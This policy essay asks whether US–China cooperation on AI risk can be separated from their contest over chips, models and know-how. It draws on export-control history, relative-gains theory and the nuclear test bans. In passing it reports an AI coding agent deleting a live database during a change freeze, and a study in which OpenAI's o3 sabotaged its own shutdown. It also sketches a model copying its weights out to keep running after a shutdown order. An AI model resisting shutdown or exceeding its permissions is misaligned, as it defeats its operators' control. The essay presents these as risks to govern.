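# Whether US–China cooperation on AI safety can be kept apart from the contest over AI technology

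## What is being contested, and what an AI risk agreement would cover

The United States and China are home to the world's leading AI companies, and both governments want to win the contest over the technology but also see it as dangerous. Since October 2022, Washington has used export controls to limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to named countries or buyers, or require a license for it. Beijing has responded with funding for Chinese chipmakers and restrictions on minerals. The two governments have also begun to discuss the risks of AI. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed in September 2026 to open a formal dialogue on AI, with a line for notifying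 each other of safety incidents.

AI is a contested technology in the sense that the United States is trying to deny China chips, models and technical knowledge, while China is trying to develop its own. An agreement on AI risk that went further than exchanging warnings might have to set rules for these same things.

Diplomats handle such an overlap in two main ways, compartmentalization and issue linkage. Compartmentalization means negotiating one issue on its own terms while disputes on other issues continue. Washington and Beijing would be compartmentalizing if they kept reporting AI accidents to each other even as one of them tightened its export rules. Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another. Beijing would be linking issues if it accepted limits on dangerous AI only in return for American chips. Compartmentalization is easiest when the issues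 are separable, meaning that what a side gains or loses on one does not depend on the outcome of the other.

### The parts AI is built from

Production starts with the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make much of the other equipment. The United States has restricted sales of advanced tools to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own licensing rules under pressure in 2023. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls, describes both countries as unwilling participants who still resisted parts of what Washington wanted.

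American law reaches foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule. If a company abroad makes a listed item using American technology, software or equipment, the United States claims the right to license its sale, even if the item never enters the United States. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, the claim covers most of the industry. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a guide to the newest controls by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the version of this rule for advanced computing chips still applies worldwide.

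Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, leads in designing them, and TSMC manufactures its most advanced ones in Taiwan. Only a few companies can make such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce. Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Washington requires a licence for advanced AI chips bound for China and refuses to license the best of them.

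A Chinese company can use advanced chips without owning them by renting time on them in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre and sending its work over the internet. American firms lead the global cloud business, but regional operators have also served this demand. One is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US and Singaporean authorities have investigated over chips that may have gone on to China. For years US export controls dealt with where chips were shipped, and many in Congress thought this left Chinese companies free to rent them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is meant to close this gap. Anyone shipping advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies whose headquarters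 or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies the trillions of operations each chip performs per second by the number of bits in each operation, then adds up the results for all the chips. An Nvidia H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Meta used some 16,000 chips of the same speed to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The rule therefore covers computing clusters far smaller than a leading developer's. An operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several networked sites. The duty continues after the chips are sold, so a data centre that later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold must apply for a licence. The Bureau will judge applications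 case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

Training turns all this computing into weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published theirs as open-weight models, which some in Washington want to ban. For a short time the United States had an export control on weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, it covered closed models whose training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. The government never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. Weights are the easiest item on the list to carry across a border, but they now have no export category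 of their own, and their protection depends largely on the developers' own security.

Know-how and staff are even harder to put on a control list. The controls on chips also cover related software and technical information, and the October 2022 rules required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories in China. But the export regulations do not cover published research, and much of what engineers know about training models has never been written down. China has its own controls, and its list of restricted technologies has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020. The United States has the stronger record at the frontier, but The Cairo Review cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, of late 2024 and early 2025, as evidence that Chinese firms could build advanced systems despite the controls. The models do show that the skill exists in China, but it is less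 clear from them how far Chinese firms would have got with unlimited chips.

### US export controls since 2022

The first package of export controls, issued on 7 October 2022, required licences to send advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose links to other chips were slow enough to fall under the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security then changed the limits in a revised chip rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023 with the stated aim of "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its military. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the revision kept the licensing requirement for all of China and closed loopholes in it. The Bureau also added 13 Chinese organisations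 involved in advanced chips to its Entity List, according to the National Law Review. American goods cannot go to a listed organisation without a licence. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

In December 2024 the US government extended its controls further up the supply chain, with new restrictions on chipmaking equipment and new foreign direct product rules (Holland & Knight, 2024). It justified them by citing the military uses of the chips China might make. The same package also covered high-bandwidth memory, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

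The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different levels of access to American chips, and it contained the short-lived control on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and allied governments had protested against. The formal repeal took another eighteen months.

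Policy on particular chips has swung more sharply. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. According to ABC News, a new rule in January 2026 put the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X under case-by-case review. By the government's measure, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. In eight months Washington went from banning the weaker chip to offering the stronger one, with no matching change in what it said about the danger, and that would matter to anyone in Beijing deciding whether to depend on American supply.

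The rule on rented chips came into force on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule. Besides the data-centre provision, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion to China. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China.

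Diplomacy may also have affected the enforcement of export controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, an official was already linking export controls to the wider US–China relationship, though the episode did not concern AI safety.

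Congress wants to write tighter limits into law. Its vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that it has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Three export bills are set to join it:

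- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.
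- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export.

These details come from Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, which Politico called "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. The three bills were still not law in the first days of December. Congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the defense bill but had yet to release the combined text. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House on its own and would strengthen the Commerce Department's authority over rented computing.

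### China's countermeasures

China's strongest means of retaliation is restricting mineral exports. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and precision equipment, and of gallium and germanium, which go into some semiconductors. Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after Washington announced its controls on memory and chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it also began requiring licences for seven rare earths. The Cairo Review describes the mineral restrictions as retaliation for American technology controls and says they were stopping production at electric vehicle makers. The timing of the December 2024 ban is consistent with retaliation for those controls, but the April measure came two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so it was at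 least as much a part of the trade war.

In October 2025 China's commerce ministry went further and copied the American method, claiming authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It also required case-by-case review for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended those rules for a year but kept the April licences. The wider trade truce was still holding when Trump left to meet Xi again in November 2026, though Tang called it fragile.

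Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington allows them to buy. In July 2025, two weeks after the United States reopened sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials then pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. MacCarthy explains that a country running its AI on American chips gives the United States a weakness to exploit, so Beijing prefers to put up with worse chips for some years. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200s it had licences for, though Faisal reports that it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

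The other half of the policy is support for domestic suppliers, above all Huawei, which is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. The state created a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and gave its third phase 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. MacCarthy argues that the American controls only speed up this drive for self-sufficiency. The controls have probably added urgency and guaranteed Huawei some customers, but the drive began eight years before they did, and lifting them would not obviously end it. Beijing still objects to new controls, and it denounced the three export bills as a threat to global supply chains when they moved towards the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

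### Four kinds of AI risk

Governments could make agreements about four different dangers. The most familiar is misuse by criminals or terrorists, such as a small group using a model to guide it through making a pathogen. The two countries might both require developers to test for such abilities and build in safeguards. MacCarthy thinks Beijing is ready to take biological and cyber risks seriously, and cites a report on frontier AI from a committee of the World Internet Conference, a body tied to China's internet regulator. The report is a sign of official interest, but it falls short of a commitment. The American rule on rented chips also lists weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but as reasons to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

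AI systems can cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the American company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The same kind of error in software that runs a power grid or a bank could do damage across borders. An agreement might commit each side to report such failures promptly.

Military escalation is the danger that AI will make a war between the two countries more likely or harder to stop. The Cairo Review describes a scenario in which Beijing moves against Taiwan because it concludes that American companies, using chips made there, are close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work). The scenario is speculative, but it requires only that Beijing believe a rival is about to pull ahead, even if that belief is wrong. Agreements in this area could include hotlines and limits on what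 militaries allow AI to decide.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, a model might copy its own weights to outside servers and keep running there after its developer ordered a shutdown. Governments might share methods for preventing this, or agree not to train systems above a certain level until developers know how to control them. To check such a limit, each side would need to know how many advanced chips the other had and how it was using them.

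## The argument that AI safety cannot be separated from the rivalry

A limit on training powerful AI systems would apply to the same chips that Washington is trying to keep out of China. Some analysts conclude from overlaps like this one that the two governments cannot negotiate over AI risk while leaving their rivalry to one side. The argument has five premises:

1. Reducing the risks of AI means restraining chips, models or know-how.
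2. The United States and China compete over these things and deny them to each other.
3. Any restraint on them therefore changes who is ahead.
4. Rivals who care who is ahead cannot settle such a restraint apart from their rivalry.
5. The issues that rivals did settle separately in the past lacked this feature.

The conclusion follows from the first four premises. Premise 5 answers the objection that Washington and Moscow signed arms agreements during the Cold War.

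Theory is most useful for testing premises 3 and 4, while the other three need evidence. Premise 1 depends on which dangers call for restraint, and premise 2 on whether a safety agreement would cover the same chips and models that the two governments withhold. Premise 5 depends on the history of nuclear testing, climate policy, and other technologies under export control.

### What it means for two issues to be separable

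One side's payoff can be written as

v(s) + w(r) + c(s, r)

where s is the set of safety terms and r is the state of the rivalry, including any export controls. The first part, v, is what the safety terms are worth on their own. The second, w, is what the state of the rivalry is worth on its own, and c is whatever depends on both together. The issues are separable when c is zero. A government then ranks the possible safety terms in the same order whatever happens in the rivalry, so its negotiators can ignore the rivalry.

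A line for reporting AI accidents comes close to this. If prompt warnings are worth 5 to Beijing, they are worth 5 whether or not Washington bans another chip. Now suppose the terms include inspections of data centres, which are also worth 5 to Beijing because they reassure it about American AI. Without export controls, inspectors in China would find nothing for Washington to punish, but with controls they might find smuggled Nvidia chips, and Washington could use the discovery to cut off the supplier. If that would reduce the value of inspections to Beijing by 7, then c is −7 and the inspections are worth −2, so Beijing would refuse them while the controls were in place but accept them otherwise.

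A restraint can be burdensome and still be separable from the rivalry. If a training limit left Beijing worse off by 7 regardless of its relations with Washington, the 7 would belong in v, and Beijing would judge the limit on its merits.

Governments sometimes choose to link issues that are separable. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The sales had done little to change what the talks could achieve, and Beijing could have resumed the talks whenever it liked. Issues are linked by subject matter when c is not zero, as with the inspectors and the smuggled chips. Neither government can end this kind of linkage by declaring the issues separate. They would have to change the terms of their cooperation, for example by having inspectors report only a site's total computing power and not where its chips came from.

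The five premises are about issues linked by their subject matter. Governments can also choose to link issues, and outsiders find it hard to tell the two kinds of link apart, because a government that has chosen to link two issues has a reason to describe the link as unavoidable.

### Dodge and Hochberg's case against AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the strongest case that AI cannot be treated as a separate problem. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American defence think tank that published the paper in July, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

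In their account, arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number. They describe AI as a general-purpose capability, which gives inspectors nothing comparable to count. The same model might prepare court papers for a lawyer, write scam emails for a hacker and help a biologist design a protein. They therefore call it "a category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Countries are really competing over the industrial base behind AI: compute, chip factories, engineers and electricity. The civilian economy runs on the same base, so a government could not limit that base for safety without also limiting its own growth and military power.

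Dodge and Hochberg also expect any agreement to favour China. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. And because China is behind in models and chips, it would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone down. They want Washington to refuse such agreements, unilaterally deny China chips, cloud access, software, intellectual property and skilled people, and press its allies to do the same.

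Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence counts against their own policy of denying China chips. They cite fraud charges that Singapore brought against three men in February 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They argue that these leaks show nobody could enforce a treaty, but denial depends on much the same policing. Denial does have one advantage, because controls that stop only half the chips still slow China down, whereas a treaty that only one side obeys could leave that side worse off than no treaty. Even so, if Washington cannot trace chips well enough to know whether China is keeping an agreement, it cannot be sure how well denial is working either.

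They also write that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, weights or talent. That is probably right for talent and for weights, which anyone can copy. Computing power is easier to measure, and the American rule on rented chips, issued four months after their paper, sets its threshold in units of processing performance. Counting chips inside a rival's borders is still much harder than setting terms for one's own exporters, because inspectors would need access to them.

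Their timetable is weaker still. They put the "half-life" of the Western chokepoints, the time it takes for half the advantage to wear away, at five to ten years. Their sources date from 2022 to 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and Washington offered China the H200. If that period began with the first controls in October 2022, half the advantage would be gone between late 2027 and late 2032. A strategy of denial would need a plan for the years after that, and the United States might get better terms by negotiating while it is still well ahead.

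The category-error argument and the half-life estimate appear in the same section of the paper. According to a note at the end, that section's ideas came out of one author's conversation with Claude 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, and the model largely wrote the text, which the authors edited. Readers therefore have less reason to take these passages as the independent judgement of two specialists, though the argument may still be sound.

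The largest gap in the argument concerns loss of control. Dodge and Hochberg report an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to stop the most capable systems from spreading. But o3 is an American model, and keeping chips from China would not make it easier to switch off. Their advice to go "as quickly as possible" would leave American developers less time to solve the problem.

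Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, start from similar premises but reach the opposite conclusion. They agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and that competition and safety are "deeply intertwined". They argue that the same was true of nuclear technology, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements and set up hotlines while competing to sell reactors abroad. They think American and Chinese interests coincide at the extremes, above all in avoiding catastrophe, but conflict over the distribution of power in less extreme outcomes. They also expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, so they see export controls as a way to gain time.

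Their essay is less clear about how to keep an agreement on the extremes from affecting the balance in the middle. They suggest that each side could verify the other's commitments by tracking its use of computing power, but then the negotiators would have to discuss chips again. Their comparison with nuclear technology also assumes that premise 5 is false.

### How relative gains can block an agreement

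Premise 4 comes from a debate in international relations about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. The realist theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?" rather than whether both will gain, because the state that gains more might use the difference to harm the other. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, built on this and called states "defensive positionalists". They may not want to dominate, but they all fear that an agreement will strengthen someone else.

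Grieco gave each state a "sensitivity coefficient", k, for how much it minds a gap between its partner's gain and its own. His formula, as given in Knowt's study notes *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for the gap. If a deal is worth 10 to the United States and 14 to China, its value to Washington is 10 − 4k, so Washington refuses only if k is above 2.5.

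In another version, k is a share between 0 and 1. The state gives weight k to the gap and weight 1 − k to its own gain, so the same deal is worth (1 − k) × 10 + k × (10 − 14), or 10 − 14k, to Washington. Washington accepts at k = 0.5, where the deal is worth 3, but refuses at k = 0.8, where the deal is worth −1.2 despite the gain of 10. The deal is worth 14 − 10k to China, which is positive at every value of k, so only the state that gains less has a reason to refuse. If the two could split the total gain of 24 evenly, each would value the deal at 12 − 12k and accept at any k below 1.

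The example also shows how relative gains make issues inseparable. If relations worsen and k rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the deal is worth 4.2 less to Washington even though its terms stay the same. That loss is an example of c, the part of the payoff that depends on the safety terms and the rivalry together. But Washington still signs at k = 0.5, so rivals can agree on an inseparable issue as long as the rivalry is not too intense.

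Much then depends on what makes k large or small. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states' concern with relative gains depends on the constraints they face, not on a fixed preference. In his model, a state worries about a rival's larger gain when the rival could profitably use it in an attack. When the losses from war would be too great for it to be a real option, the worry fades and cooperation becomes possible. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, draws the same lesson from Powell's later work, that concern with relative gains is an effect of the security environment, for instance of whether attack is easier than defence.

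By Powell's reasoning, k should be fairly low between the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons and so neither could expect to profit from a war. But if a lead in AI let one side find the other's missile submarines or disable its command systems, the side behind would have good reason to fear the gap. How much each government minds being behind therefore depends partly on how decisive it thinks a lead would be, and nobody can yet measure that.

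The number of competitors may also matter. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. If there are several rivals, two that cooperate can both pull ahead of the rest, which helps make up for one gaining more than the other. Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns When the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later argued that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions. The dispute makes little difference to AI, since the contest at the frontier is largely between two countries, and Snidal and Grieco agree that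 relative gains hinder cooperation between two states.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated. A limit on training probably fits this description, since a country that secretly exceeded it could get ahead. A warning line fits it less well because, although either side might hide an embarrassing accident, it would gain little by ignoring the other's warnings.

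### Whether every restraint changes who is ahead

Premise 3 is too strong, because two rivals can hold back together. Suppose American developers have 100 units of compute and Chinese developers have 40. A ceiling of 60 would reduce American compute by 40 units and leave Chinese compute unchanged, so the American advantage would shrink from 2.5:1 to 1.5:1. If each side instead gave up half its compute, they would have 50 and 20, and the advantage would still be 2.5:1. Dodge and Hochberg's warning that a general slowdown would help China applies to the ceiling, but not in the same way to the halving.

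The halving would cut the difference between the two sides from 60 units to 30, and negotiators could argue over whether the ratio or the difference mattered more. Compute is also only one part of a lead. During a slowdown, Chinese developers could keep improving their algorithms or train their models on the outputs of American ones. So a restraint may well shift who is ahead, but its terms determine how far and in which direction. Some restraints on models would hardly affect the lead. For example, if both countries made developers stop their models from helping users build pathogens, neither would lose much ground.

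A restraint that changes who is ahead also need not harm either side if both share the danger. A lead is worth little to a country that has lost control of the system that gave it the lead. Suppose being ahead is worth 10 to the United States, an AI catastrophe is worth −90, and p is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody holds back. The expected value of racing is then 10(1 − p) − 90p, or 10 − 100p. An agreement that removed both the lead and the danger would be worth 0, so Washington should prefer it once p is above 10%. If a catastrophe is worth −990, the threshold drops to 1%. China is behind, so it would lose from the race even without a catastrophe and should prefer the agreement at any p.

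These sums hold only if the agreement would work, both sides would keep it, and officials believe in the danger. An official who puts p near zero will see only the lost lead. The sums also apply only to harms that would fall on both countries. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks endangers everyone if criminals get it, but it is also a weapon for the government that has it, so that government would lose a real advantage by giving it up.

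### How far rivals can still agree

Premise 4 has a similar fault. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argues that relative gains can block a mutually beneficial agreement only if two conditions hold. The states must be unable to promise credibly that whichever becomes stronger will not use its strength to extract more later, and they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power.

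The first condition probably holds for AI. Neither government can bind its successors, and a country that has already fallen behind may be unable to retaliate, which is the usual remedy for a broken promise. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that once one side can eliminate the other, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The problem would get worse if AI systems did more AI research, because a small early lead could then grow quickly.

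The second condition is more doubtful. The halving of compute suggests that the two sides could specify a division that roughly preserves the balance. They might still fail to agree on it, because each side may hold out for a better share even though it knows an agreement would help it. Fearon treats this as a different problem, which often delays an agreement but does not rule one out. In one example from his model, winning the dispute is worth 20% more than accepting the worse deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest version of the bargaining, the two sides settle within a year about 63% of the time.

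Fearon also doubted that relative gains had blocked as many agreements as realists thought. Case studies of American trade talks with Europe and Japan showed governments fighting hard for advantage, but he found little evidence that they feared military threats or economic extortion later. Such fears are more plausible for AI than they were for trade, since Washington justifies its chip controls by the military uses of the chips. Even in military matters, though, a government may refuse to negotiate because it is holding out for better terms. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", which Fearon reads as a reason to wait for a better deal. Dodge and Hochberg also want to use an American advantage to wear down a rival, but they do not propose to negotiate afterwards.

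In his model, the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, because those terms will bind them for longer. The United States and China might therefore find it easier to agree on a one-year limit on AI training than a permanent one, though the one-year limit would give them less protection.

Sensitivity to relative gains also varies by issue. Grieco notes that the political scientist Charles Lipson expected it only in security relationships. Even within AI, a government can be more sensitive about one item than another. The Trump administration was willing to let China buy the H200 chip in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, but it withheld the more powerful Blackwell chips. It probably would not have allowed either sale if it had cared only about relative gains.

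Refusing to cooperate can itself harm a state's security. Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that states must consider how far economic conflict makes a potential enemy more dangerous. Much of his case assumed several great powers, which fits AI poorly, but this point does not depend on that assumption. Brundage and Werner fear that Beijing would cut corners on safety, or even go to war, if it came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

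Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate on disputed issues by limiting their military competition, but only up to a point he calls the "war constraint". If AI works the same way, the United States and China could keep to limits that left neither exposed to attack, even while relations were hostile, but limits strict enough to expose one of them would have to wait until the rivalry eased.

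## Nuclear testing and climate: how separate they were

Premise 5 is that when rivals dealt with a shared danger separately from their other disputes, the agreement did not involve technology that one of them was withholding from the other. The two usual examples are nuclear testing, which Washington and Moscow limited during the Cold War, and climate change, on which Washington and Beijing worked together during a trade war. In both cases the governments regulated explosions or emissions while competing over other things.

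### What the test bans forbid and allow

In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the first ban on nuclear tests, which covered explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (Centre for International Law, 1963) allows an underground explosion if no radioactive debris leaves the country that sets it off. One stated purpose was to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". Fallout endangered both sides, and they could reduce it without giving up work on better weapons. They moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out well over half of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing.

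The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including those underground. Its preamble gives the ban a more ambitious purpose, "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). The nuclear powers were competing to build better warheads and kept their designs secret. Those that signed therefore accepted a restraint on a contest they were still in, and to that extent premise 5 is wrong.

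But they did not accept limits on the underlying technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* gives the US government's reading of the treaty, under which computer modelling, laser fusion, some experiments with fissile material, and the design and production of warheads all remain lawful without a nuclear explosion. Negotiators even rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because it would have been costly to verify.

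This freedom most benefits countries that have already conducted many tests. *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Zimmerman and Dorn, 2002) judged that American designers could use records from more than 1,000 tests to adapt proven warheads, and could even produce new ones through simulation if the designs stayed close to tested ones. China had carried out only 45 tests. India refused to sign, objecting among other things that the treaty left laboratory methods to the powers that already had them. Russia and China signed even though the ban helped to preserve the American lead.

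### Detecting an explosion from outside

Both treaties banned the kinds of test that the parties could check for. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles, which aircraft and ground stations can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. But in 1963 seismologists could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered two or three, so the negotiators left underground tests out.

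Detection has improved since then. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), has 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities in operation. They record seismic waves, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and it picked up all six tests that North Korea declared, according to an earlier CTBTO statement (2026). Nobody has to enter a laboratory or learn how a warhead works. States can therefore check each other's compliance without revealing the technology they are competing over, which is the best reason for calling testing separable.

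For very small tests, that advantage disappears. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting one at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. An American official put the event's magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO had recorded two tremors twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to judge the cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) firmly denied the accusation.

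On-site inspections might settle such a dispute, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. So far 179 countries have ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it cannot take effect until nine particular states also ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

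The big powers have nonetheless refrained from openly testing since the 1990s. That restraint is now in doubt because both Washington and Moscow threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites to show they are keeping to the ban. The Trump administration has been pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, though it is also worried about the growth of China's arsenal (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). If small tests matter, checking a test ban requires access to secret sites, as checking a limit on AI training might.

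### The supercomputer dispute

A country that gives up nuclear testing needs another way to find out whether its ageing warheads still work. Lasers and supercomputers made it possible to stop testing, according to a report on Connecticut Public (2025). Scientists run a mathematical model of an explosion, compare the results with records of real tests, and use the model to predict what a worn or altered part would do. In the 1990s the United States and Japan made the most powerful computers, and Washington controlled their export. The test ban made those computers more valuable to Russia's weapons laboratories because it ended test explosions.

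Russia's weapons laboratories began trying to buy American computers before the treaty was finished. In November 1995 the American company Convex applied for licences to sell three computers to Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, Russia's two main centres of warhead design. It later withdrew two applications and redirected the third machine to an institute in Moscow. In February 1996 IBM applied to sell one to Arzamas-16. The stated uses were civilian, such as monitoring pollution.

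American export rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under limits that took effect in January 1996, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in Russia, or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian one. The exporter also needed a licence for a computer of any speed if it knew the computer would help with nuclear weapons.

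Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, then asked for a much faster Convex machine, the SPP 2000. He told the US energy secretary in a letter of 9 September 1996 that it would "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Congress's auditors doubted that the Russian laboratories had any computer above 3,500 MTOPS. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996) rated the SPP 2000 at about 34,500 MTOPS, which Johnson's *Export Controls* (1997) later lowered to 22,275.

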